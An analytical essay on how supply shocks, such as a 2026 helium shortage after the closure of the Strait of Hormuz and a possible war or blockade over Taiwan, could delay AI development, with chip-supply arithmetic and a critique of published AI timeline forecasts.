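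Taiwan entered the crisis more exposed than any other major buyer. It got nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Two other possible sources then restricted sales. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*).

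*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to all three by mid-July. In under five months, Asian chipmakers had replaced a supplier that had provided most of Taiwan's helium imports.

Stocks and recycling gave them time to do it. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses. At that rate, a stock that would otherwise last one month lasts five to ten. A Moody's analyst quoted in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) says that underground storage caverns also hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

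Helium was a trivial cost for the most profitable companies. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war, but chipmakers buy only about a quarter of the world's helium. In a $6 billion market, that share is worth $1.5 billion a year, or about three days of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker with much lower margins, expected helium to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year.

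Scientists fared worse. When suppliers ration helium, they serve chipmakers and hospitals first and give researchers the same priority as sellers of party balloons, according to a market consultant quoted in Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). A chemist in St Louis heard of laboratories whose suppliers had halved their allotments. An imaging centre in Boston could not get liquid helium from its usual supplier and faced shutting down a magnet. In Japan, laboratories without recycling equipment had to switch off instruments.

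The shortage also put some pressure on smaller chipmakers. Marketplace reports that one of the three companies supplying Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota restricted its allocations. But a chemist who follows the shortage told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant.

### Chips, money and models by December 2026

Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. At the end of July, Wang still found no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan (*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, 2026).

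TSMC's results are the best evidence for AI chips specifically. Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, up 41.2 per cent from a year earlier, and a company forecast of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, puts TSMC's operating margin at 58.7 per cent, up from about 51 per cent a year before. Gross margin fell slightly from the previous quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to the company's newest manufacturing process, not to energy or helium.

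Energy prices also stayed within the range that Epoch AI considered safe for fabs. European gas cost about €73 per megawatt-hour on 1 October, compared with €32 before the war. This increase seriously burdens households and factories with thin margins, but it is far less than tenfold.

The large cloud companies' spending on data centres kept growing, which suggests that the war did not derail construction worldwide. Epoch AI thought it plausible that developers would drop particular projects in Europe or Asia, but we can't tell from the companies' total spending whether they did.

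Gulf projects are still in danger. According to Strategic Energy Map, a missile damaged the Riyadh tower of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, on 19 November. Two days later Iran attacked American-linked bases in Bahrain.

Gulf states' oil income recovered more than shipping through Hormuz did. EconoTimes' *Severe Hormuz Shipping Threat Tests Gulf Oil Export Recovery* (2026) reports that these states exported 13.9 million barrels of crude a day in September, more than three quarters of the pre-war level, despite the lack of traffic through the strait. Oil cost about $99 a barrel at the end of that month, compared with $72.50 before the war. Three quarters of the pre-war volume at that price brings in about 2 per cent more revenue than the full volume did before the war.

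This calculation is rough because sellers also had to pay for longer routes and expensive insurance, and the 4.4 million barrels a day they had regained since August could easily disappear again. Qatar, which depends on gas, did much worse. Still, the region as a whole probably had more money to invest by autumn than Epoch AI had reason to expect in April. Anthropic's share sale in November also suggests that leading developers could raise money without depending on the Gulf.

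AI models also continued to improve. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed covers the first eight months of the war, and the leading developers kept releasing new models into the autumn. But this is weaker evidence than TSMC's output. Chips take several months to be fabricated, packaged and installed in data centres, so developers trained most of the models released in 2026 on chips made before the war. A loss of chip production in the summer might not affect models until 2027.

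### The missing comparison

Rising sales do not prove that the war did no harm, because TSMC might have grown even faster without it. Forecasts made before the war give some indication of what would have happened in peacetime. In January 2026, TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30 per cent in dollars over the year and planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion. Its revenue then grew by 41 per cent in the third quarter, and Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026) reports investment plans of up to $64 billion. TSMC usually forecasts cautiously, but these figures make a large loss of production very unlikely.

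A small loss could easily have escaped notice. If the war cut TSMC's third-quarter sales by 5 per cent, they would have grown by 49 per cent without it, which would not have seemed strange in such a strong year. Losing 5 per cent of a year's new AI chips would delay AI by about two weeks at the present growth rate of world compute. The evidence therefore rules out a delay of many months so far, but not one of a few weeks.

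The wider economic effects may take longer to appear. Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed above $116 a barrel on 23 October (Hislop, 2026, *Iran Hormuz Talks Stall as Oil Tops $116*) and at $94.79 on 1 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices*). Oil at these prices can raise inflation and interest rates, making it more expensive for AI companies to borrow. If high oil prices eventually cause a recession, the war's main effect on AI could come after the helium shortage has ended.

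### Where high margins stop helping

Epoch AI's prediction has held up well, and its argument from high margins explains much of what happened. The limits of that argument become clearer with some arithmetic. Suppose a disaster removes a share s of the world's supply of some input, and chipmakers normally use a share c of it. If chipmakers can outbid everyone else, they still get all they need as long as:

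1 − s ≥ c

Other buyers then lose s/(1 − c) of their normal supply, so the shortage falls more heavily on people who cannot pay as much.

The table applies this to helium, of which chipmakers use about a quarter. It uses Hutcheson's figures for 2025, when Qatar produced 33 per cent of the world's helium and the United States and Canada together produced 46 per cent. It assumes that stocks have run out and nobody else produces more.

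| Supply lost | Share of world supply | Loss to other buyers | Loss to chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 33% | 44% | None |
| United States and Canada | 46% | 61% | None |
| Qatar, the United States and Canada | 79% | 100% | 16% |
| Every supplier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row roughly matches 2026, and the 44 per cent loss for other buyers is close to the halved allotments that laboratories reported. The third row shows the risk that Asian chipmakers took on when they switched to American helium. With Qatar still mostly offline, a failure in North America would leave even the highest bidders short. Linde and Air Products, two of the largest suppliers, both store helium at Beaumont on the Texas coast, where hurricanes are common. Makers of AI chips might still get enough helium, because they could outbid makers of cheaper chips for what was left.

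Chipmakers cannot always secure the remaining supply by paying more. China's export ban and Russia's controls kept helium at home regardless of what foreign buyers offered. As Tom's Hardware points out, priority access does not solve a physical shortage. Neon was riskier than helium because chipmakers use most of the world's purified supply and had few other buyers to outbid. For neon, stockpiles, lower consumption and new producers mattered more than chipmakers' high margins.

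Nvidia's high margins would let it pay several times the present price for each chip, but paying more would not help if a sole supplier stopped producing. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. None of the disruptions since 2020 stopped those fabs or ASML for long. AI did not visibly slow during the four shocks, which is good evidence that it can withstand expensive gas and scarce materials, but very weak evidence that it could withstand a war over Taiwan.

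## A war or blockade over Taiwan: how long a loss of chips would delay AI

Taiwan's chip factories kept working through the pandemic, the 2021 drought and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop them for months or years, and other companies could replace only part of what they make.

### What Taiwan makes, and who could replace it

A fab makes an AI chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and another plant makes its stacks of fast memory. A packaging plant then joins them on a single base, usually with a TSMC method called CoWoS. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI, and does nearly all of its most advanced fabrication and packaging in Taiwan. South Korean companies make most of the memory.

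Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of CoWoS advanced packaging capacity and fast memory, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, computers and other products. Fabs outside TSMC made about 10 per cent of advanced logic, almost as much as those AI chips used.

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, AI companies could therefore get much of the logic chip supply they need by outbidding phone makers. Epoch AI counts 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers made worldwide over the period, which puts AI's share at about 400,000, or 33,000 a month. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 a month at its first Arizona fab, about 60 per cent of that. AI's needs have grown since, but TSMC is also expanding in Arizona. The first fab has been producing in volume since late 2024, with yields matching Taiwan's,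 according to TrendForce. TSMC said on its October 2026 results call that a second, more advanced fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

Packaging would be much harder to replace. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that TSMC has to send chips made in Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging, and they think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. TrendForce reports that TSMC has only begun preparatory work on its first packaging plant in Arizona. A war in 2028 could therefore leave American fabs with good wafers but too few places to package them.

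There is little spare packaging capacity anywhere. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that tight packaging supply was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing method from Intel. Intel's packaging plants in the United States and Malaysia would be especially valuable in a war, but chip designers would have to adapt their products before the plants could package them.

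Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic. Wei, who has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from switching manufacturer, warned that it takes about five years to learn a new technology, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. But Nvidia used Samsung for a generation of graphics chips in 2020 and went back to TSMC for the next one in 2022, which suggests that a customer can switch within a normal design cycle of about two years if the factory already exists.

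Chinese chipmakers could do little for American AI companies, since the two countries would probably stop trading chips in a war. The chipmakers could keep supplying China, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that Chinese AI chips perform worse and are hard to make in large numbers without the advanced lithography machines that export controls keep out of the country.

The world's dependence on Taiwan for chips will fall slowly. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in 12 American fabrication and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Once complete, TSMC's Arizona site should have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for its newest chips. But over the next few years TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. A war in 2035 would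 leave the world with more chipmaking capacity than a war in 2028, but the loss of Taiwan's chips would still be severe.

### How a conflict would stop production

A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan depends on imported gas for much of its electricity and stores less than two weeks' supply. The government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting power to other users, as it cut water to farmers during the drought. It couldn't do so for many months, because Taiwan also imports its coal and the fabs need a steady supply of foreign chemicals and spare parts.

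Finished chips leave by air. If China stopped ships but let aircraft through, customers would keep receiving chips until the fabs ran short of supplies. If it closed the airspace too, deliveries would stop immediately, even if every fab kept running.

Production would recover fairly quickly after a blockade, because the machines and engineers would still be there. Samsung needed more than a month to return to full output after the Texas freeze, so Taiwan might lose four or five months of production from a three-month blockade.

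China might also try to take over the industry without destroying it. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which military exercises close off the island until TSMC has lost more than half its market value. Beijing then offers to buy 51 per cent of the company and to protect traffic to and from Taiwan if the sale goes through. The United States would find it harder to fire the first shot against such a move than to help repel an invasion. The world might lose only a few months of chips, but China would decide who could buy them afterwards.

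An invasion would do far more lasting damage. Bombs could destroy fabs, engineers could flee or refuse to work, and foreign suppliers could stop servicing the machines. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, note that the chip-printing machines need constant attention and might not run for even a day without it.

Taiwan could also disable its own fabs. Yadav and Reason doubt that a threat to blow them up would deter China, which cares far more about the island than about its chips. Demolition would also hurt morale in Taiwan and give the United States less reason to fight for it. They consider sabotage of key equipment more credible. For example, engineers could easily ruin the delicate tools that make photomasks, the patterned plates fabs need to print circuits onto chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, could remotely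 disable its machines in Taiwan.

Sabotage of this kind denies China the fabs but might allow Taiwan to repair them later, so the delay would depend heavily on who controlled the island after the war. If Taiwan survived and its engineers returned, some production could restart within months. If China won, ASML would probably refuse to repair the machines, and the rest of the world would have to build replacement fabs.

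China might want to destroy Taiwan's fabs rather than capture them. In Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, an analyst argues that a war that knocked out both Taiwan and South Korea would make China the world's largest chipmaker. This would be much worse for AI than losing Taiwan's fabs alone, because the world would also lose Samsung's fabs and most production of fast memory.

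### The chance of a conflict

American officials have for years treated 2027 as a dangerous year because Xi Jinping told the Chinese military to be ready to take Taiwan by then. But *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 October carried by The Straits Times, cites people familiar with American thinking who say an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has disrupted the Chinese military and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs it. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If it doesn't, the officials expect the danger to rise.

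The official assessments give no percentages and concern invasion, though other actions could also stop the chips. In their annual report of March 2026, the American intelligence agencies said that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and would prefer to gain control of Taiwan without force. A blockade is compatible with both statements. US senator Tammy Duckworth thinks that an economic blockade in 2028 may be more likely than a full invasion, and that China could present it as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

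The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money: a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030, probably not counting blockades. The post gives Xi's age as 72, which dates these odds to between mid-2025 and mid-2026, before the officials' reassessment. Together they imply a chance of about 10 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029, if China has not already invaded.

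In an Atlantic Council survey published in February 2025, 65 per cent of more than 350 strategists agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is not the probability of an attack, because someone who thinks an attack is 55 per cent likely may agree as readily as someone who is certain. A survey published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2024 covered China's abilities instead. About a quarter of the American experts thought China could carry out an effective invasion, while about 80 per cent thought it could impose a blockade.

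A reasonable hazard rate for a conflict that stops most of Taiwan's chip production is perhaps 1 to 2 per cent in 2027 and 3 to 5 per cent a year from 2028. This is well below the Manifold odds, even though it includes long blockades. It is lower because people have little incentive to correct a play-money market on a distant event, the post's author thought 22 per cent a bit high, and the officials have better information about China's military. The risk is still large, adding up to 7 to 12 per cent by the end of 2029 and 20 to 32 per cent by the end of 2034.

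### How long replacement would take

Published estimates run from under two years to fifteen, partly because they measure different things. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A rival could match TSMC's technology in that time and still make far fewer chips. Wei's five-year estimate covers both learning the technology and reaching high volume, but it describes peacetime, when customers can wait.

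The same post quotes a much bleaker claim, that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The argument is that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, and that its engineers' knowledge would take longer to rebuild than its factories. Samsung and Intel also depend on materials and parts from Taiwan, so their fabs might stop too.

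The length of the delay depends mainly on whether those other fabs could keep running. If they could, fifteen years is far too pessimistic, because a tenth of the world's advanced logic chips come from outside TSMC, and chips of that quality didn't exist in the early 2000s. If they couldn't run without Taiwanese inputs, the early losses would be much worse than the loss of TSMC alone. But the rest of the industry would have a strong incentive to copy those inputs, and a speciality chemical is usually easier to copy than a leading fab.

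The supply of printing machines gives another way to estimate the delay. ASML had shipped roughly 300 of its most advanced type by the end of 2025 and was making about 50 a year. Yadav and Reason say that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines. If this also holds for the most advanced type, and nearly all of TSMC's are in Taiwan, replacing the machines there would take about three years of ASML's output. Replacing only the capacity used for AI, at its 2025 share of advanced logic, would take the equivalent of about 36 machines, or less than nine months of output.

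New fabs also need buildings and trained staff. TSMC and its partners built the Kumamoto plant in less than two years, but the first Arizona fab took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production. After an invasion, a severe shortage lasting 20 months to three years seems most likely for AI chips alone. Five years is plausible if packaging proves hard to move or South Korea is also at war. A 15-year shortage would probably require a much wider collapse of trade.

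### Installed chips and new ones

Most of the chips already running in data centres are far from Taiwan and would keep working through a war. AI companies would therefore have about as much computing power just after an invasion as they had before it, but they would lose the growth that new chips would have provided.

Suppose for simplicity that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, although it is now growing faster. Over 20 months, it would normally grow 3.2-fold. If a war cuts new supply to a fifth of its pre-war rate for those 20 months, the stock grows only about 1.2-fold. In peacetime it would have grown that much in less than four months, so the delay is about 16 months.

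The general formula is:

delay = T − ln(1 + s·g·T) / g

T is the length of the disruption in years, s is the share of pre-war supply that continues, and g is the logarithmic growth rate of the stock, which is 0.69 when the stock doubles every year. Pre-war supply adds g times the stock per year, so during the disruption the stock grows by s·g·T times its pre-war size. The last term is the time the same gain would have taken in peacetime.

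The growth rate of the chip stock has little effect on the delay, which depends far more on how long the disruption lasts and what share of supply survives. If supply falls to a fifth of normal for 20 months, the delay is 16 months if the stock would otherwise have grown 1.25-fold a year, and 17 months if it would have grown 3.4-fold. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* gives the higher rate for a leading American company.

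AI companies could reduce the delay by moving chips from serving customers to research. Suppose they use half their compute for research and training. Raising that share to 80 per cent would give them 1.6 times as much research compute without new chips, equal to about eight months of growth at the normal rate of one doubling a year. The table shows the delay at the end of the disruption with and without this move.

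| New supply, relative to before the war | Duration | Growth of the stock | Normal growth | Delay | Delay after moving chips to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | None | 1.2-fold | 3 months | None |
| Half | 20 months | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 12 months | 4 months |
| A fifth | 20 months | 1.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 16 months | 8 months |
| None | 20 months | None | 3.2-fold | 20 months | 12 months |
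| A fifth | 5 years | 1.7-fold | 32-fold | 4.2 years | 3.6 years |

Companies can make this move only once, and they would lose revenue just when a war had frightened their investors. With chips so scarce, though, they could raise prices and serve only the customers who pay most. The move also helps less if a company's compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, since a 1.6-fold gain would then equal only three and a half months of growth.

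The 16-month delay would grow to 18 months if a tenth of the chip stock failed each year and new supply also had to replace the failed chips. Software progress that accelerates itself would shorten the delay, because research could then speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

The length of the delay depends more on how supply recovers after the 20 months than on either of these. If supply jumps to the level planned before the war, the 16-month delay shrinks to about six months a year later and three months the year after that. A long blockade might lead to roughly this recovery if it left the fabs intact and let TSMC finish its new ones. If supply returns to its pre-war level and starts doubling again from there, the delay settles at about 20 months. If production has to start doubling from a fifth of its pre-war level, the delay keeps growing until it approaches four years. After an invasion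 that destroyed the fabs, supply would probably recover along a path between those last two cases, so a forecaster should assume a lasting delay of two to three years rather than 16 months.

### What else a war would change

A war would also cause a deep recession. A 2022 study for the industry projected that American output would fall by 11 per cent if the country lost access to Taiwan's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A forecaster should not simply add the delay from such a recession to the delay from the missing chips, because a shortage of money has little further effect when there are hardly any chips to buy. The recession would matter later, if companies could no longer afford the new fabs and data centres.

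Governments might fund AI as a weapon. Wartime programmes have sped up chosen fields before, but a state AI programme during a war over Taiwan would be short of chips, and its quickest option would be to take them from civilian uses. That could speed up the leading project even while the world's total compute was not growing, although secrecy and military control might slow the exchange of ideas.

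Attacks on data centres would lengthen the delay. Iran has already struck ordinary data centres in the Gulf, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that both sides might attack fabs and data centres if they came to see AI as decisive. At one doubling a year, losing 10 per cent of installed chips would delay AI by about two months, and losing half would delay it by a year. China and the United States might also disrupt each other's power grids with cyberattacks, which could idle many more chips than they destroyed.

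It is unclear whether a war or blockade would favor the United States or China. The post argues that the United States might keep much of its lead, because China also depends on Taiwan for many of its chips and American companies already own more chips. The United States would also have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel. China's chip factories would probably keep running unless the United States bombed them, but they are less advanced.

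The effect of a war on the American lead in compute depends heavily on China's own production, as a rough calculation shows. In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a leading American company starts in May 2025 with nine times the compute of its main Chinese rival. The American company's compute then grows 3.4-fold a year and the Chinese company's fivefold, so they draw level in January 2031. By January 2028 the American lead would be down to about 3.2-fold. If a war then stopped the American company's growth and left the Chinese company's unchanged, the Chinese company would catch up within nine months. If the war also slowed the Chinese company's growth to twofold a year, catching up would take 20 months. If it stopped both companies' growth, the American lead would not change.

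A peace deal could matter as much as the fighting. The post suggests that the United States might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, to end a blockade. Total compute could then recover quickly while the American lead disappeared.

### Whether AI would cause the war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could easily start before Chinese or American leaders pay much attention to advanced AI, which would make it an outside shock to AI development. China has claimed Taiwan since long before the AI boom, and Xi may want to take it in his lifetime or before China's shrinking population weakens the country. According to the post, most AI forecasts instead assume that any such war would be largely about AI.

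The post concedes that the argument matters less to someone confident that AI will take off before 2030. The argument has since become somewhat weaker for near milestones, because Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, while American officials see the main danger over Taiwan in 2028 or later. It is still strong for anyone who puts much probability on advanced AI arriving in the 2030s.

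AI could also make a war more likely. People have long hoped that Taiwan's chips would protect it, because China would not want to lose them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have weakened this protection by cutting China off from the best chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, attacking Taiwan might seem a way to prevent that and achieve unification. They would have a reason to act soon, since an attack would hurt American AI less once the chip plants in Arizona could operate without Taiwan.

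Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most. China's economy is fragile, its military has little combat experience, and its leaders may think the talk of imminent superhuman AI is exaggerated. But if AI progress has even a modest effect on the chance of war, the two are not independent. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone at the end of 2029 and puts the chance of war at a constant 3 per cent a year, which makes the chance of war before the milestone 9 per cent. If visible progress in AI doubles the annual risk to 6 per cent in the last two years, the chance of war before the milestone rises to 14 per cent.

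The extra risk of war is concentrated in the futures where AI advances fastest. A forecaster who uses the same hazard rate for every future will therefore underestimate the chance that war delays advanced AI that would otherwise have arrived early. The delay would probably also be longer in those futures, because a country that went to war to stop its rival's AI would have good reason to attack data centres as well as chip factories.

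## What forecasters have said, and what they leave out

Few published AI forecasts give wars, pandemics or depressions a probability of their own. The fullest attempt is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), by Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a competition held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. The competition's judges had put it at between about 10 and 45 per cent.

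They listed ten things that all had to go right, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten numbers. Five concern technology and manufacturing, one concerns regulation, and one concerns the possibility that AI itself advises people to slow down. The other three concern war, pandemics and economic depression.

### Counting war, pandemics and depression

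The table splits pandemics in two, as the essay does. The 28 per cent follows from the other figures in its row.

| Shock | Chance by the end of 2042 | Chance that it then delays AI past the deadline | Chance of avoiding such a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Natural pandemic as deadly as the Spanish flu | 18% | 28% | 95% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 to 6% | Not stated | 95% |
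| Depression | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| All of these | | | 60% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they are not experts on war and rely heavily on other forecasters. They leaned towards about a 30 per cent chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10 per cent chance of a global war. They then settled on 40 per cent for severe war of any kind, because a country about to lose its exports and military standing to a rival's AI might attack first. The first two risks combine to 37 per cent if they are independent, or 30 per cent if every global war begins over Taiwan. Wars provoked by AI therefore account for between 3 and 10 of the 40 percentage points. A forecaster who wants to count only outside shocks should subtract those points.

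They used a study of past epidemics that implies a 1 per cent annual chance of a natural pandemic like the Spanish flu, which they take to have killed about ten times as many people as Covid-19 had by 2023. They expected vaccines and other countermeasures, some developed with AI's help, to prevent most such pandemics from delaying AI for long. They were more worried about engineered pandemics, because the same AI progress would make dangerous pathogens easier to design. Covid-19 did not visibly slow AI, which supports a low figure for mild pandemics but is weak evidence about one ten times as deadly.

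They treat the Great Depression as the only downturn in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology, because patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent. That is a very strict standard. The telecoms bust roughly halved investment in networks without causing a depression, and a similar fall in spending on chips would delay AI by several months. Funding crises that matter to AI probably happen more often than once in 200 years, but most would cause a much shorter delay than a depression.

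The three shocks have little effect on the essay's conclusion. Without them, the final answer rises from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent. The five technical steps alone multiply to about 1 per cent, so the very low total comes mostly from pessimism about technology. A reader who rejects that pessimism can still use the 60 per cent estimate for the shocks.

But the 60 per cent is the chance of meeting a deadline, not an estimate of delay. A war that delayed AI from 2032 to 2038 would not affect it, but a delay from December 2042 to January 2043 would count in full. This also explains why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give less pessimistic figures for 2100: a 90 per cent chance of avoiding derailment by war, 95 per cent for pandemics and 98 per cent for depressions, or 84 per cent together. A severe war is more likely over 77 years than over 20, but it could delay AI by decades and AI could still arrive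 by 2100.

The essay assumes that if transformative AI arrives by 2043, it will most probably arrive near the end of the period. It advises readers to reduce the derailment figures substantially if they expect transformative AI within five or ten years. A 60 per cent chance of avoiding all three shocks over twenty years is equivalent to a risk of about 2.5 per cent a year that at least one occurs. At that rate, the chance of avoiding all three is 77 per cent over ten years, 88 per cent over five and 93 per cent over three.

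### Two objections

One reader objected that the essay counts the same trouble several times, because disasters cause one another. The First World War contributed to the Great Depression, which contributed to the Second World War. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century look fairly independent, and that they had tried to estimate the chance of each shock assuming the others did not happen. If they did, multiplying the probabilities is correct. However, the historical rates they started from include pandemics and depressions that came with wars.

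The dispute can't change the result by much. If every pandemic or depression that derailed AI coincided with a war that would have derailed it anyway, the chance of escaping all three would rise from 60 to 70 per cent.

The same reader suggested that a war might intensify the race to build AI. In the essay's arithmetic, a war can leave AI's chances unchanged or end them, but it can't improve them. That is a gap, given how quickly the United States developed radar and the atomic bomb in wartime. It matters less for a war over Taiwan, the most likely cause of a long delay according to the essay, because a government trying to build AI faster would still be short of chips.

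### Which of the essay's assumptions have aged

The estimate that looks worst in hindsight is the one for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AI only a 16 per cent chance of doing human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and thought it 80 per cent likely that a human-level AI would need a number within a factor of 10,000 of that.

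Today's models do a lot of expert work with far less computation. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for an AI researcher's working day comes to about 17 tokens a second over eight hours. If each token takes a trillion operations, that is 1.7 × 10^13 operations a second, about six million times less than the lower estimate for the brain. Current models still can't do everything a person can, and an AI that could might need more computation. But the gap is so large that the 16 per cent now looks much too low.

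They also gave only a 40 per cent chance that AI would learn faster than people do, because many human skills take years of practice in which each attempt depends on feedback from the last. AI companies have since trained models on huge numbers of simulated tasks in parallel, with great success in programming and mathematics. The concern is still reasonable for work where feedback is slow or hard to simulate.

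The essay also doubted that AI would speed up its own development before it was transformative, mainly because no earlier technology had done anything similar. Steam engines, electricity and computer chips helped to improve themselves only gradually. The essay added that willingness to spend, rather than a shortage of clever people, limited research. METR's finding that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is strong evidence against this view, although spending has also risen enormously.

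The essay's figures for robots, and for building enough chips and power stations, have held up better. Its definition of transformative AI includes nearly all valuable physical work, and faster software research doesn't by itself produce robots or chip factories. A forecaster could therefore now expect AI to automate most office work within a few years but take much longer to meet the essay's full definition. The forecaster would then need to make quite different allowances for war and economic depression for each milestone.

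### Forecasts that assume nothing goes wrong

The AI Futures Project, the research group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, now deliberately leaves slowdowns out of its dates. This is a change from early 2026, when the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defined its all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world.

In August 2026 the group acknowledged that it had not been clear about this. Its supporting material implied that it allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but it had given them little thought, and some members had explicitly assumed that there would be none. It decided that its future forecasts would assume that AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Its only example of a slowdown is government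 intervention.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the following dates for Automated Coder on that assumption, but confusingly still calls them "all-things-considered".

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
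| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group has since updated these views. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher (one able to replace a company's human researchers) to 2027. At the same time, they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that they now infer from METR's report.

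The condition changed too. Taken literally, the August wording excludes a war or a credit crunch, because either would make AI progress more slowly than technology allowed. The November forecast excludes only substantial deliberate slowdowns.

Forecasters have good reason to leave out deliberate slowdowns. A government deciding whether to restrain AI needs to know how fast AI would advance without restraint, so a date that already included the chance of restraint would be less useful. This argument doesn't apply to recessions and most wars, because they don't depend on what the reader decides about AI. Someone planning a power station or a research programme needs to know when AI will actually arrive.

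A broad condition also makes a forecast hard to grade. If Automated Coder came two years late after a recession, the group could reasonably say that its condition had failed, and nobody could tell how much of the error came from the recession and how much from the model. The group could reduce this problem by listing the events it excludes and roughly estimating their combined effect.

That effect is small for near dates. Suppose each year brings a 3 per cent chance of a shock that delays all unfinished work by two years. Kokotajlo's 50 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 then falls to about 49 per cent, and Lifland's 50 per cent chance by January 2030 falls to about 48. The date by which Lifland gives a 90 per cent chance moves more, from 2070 to 2072 or 2073, because the chance of at least one such shock by then is about 74 per cent, and there could be several.

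Doubts about the forecasting model itself matter more than this two-point correction. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. Lifland pushes dates later to allow for modelling mistakes and shortages of training data. The group understandably worked on these problems first, but it could report the two-point correction in a sentence.

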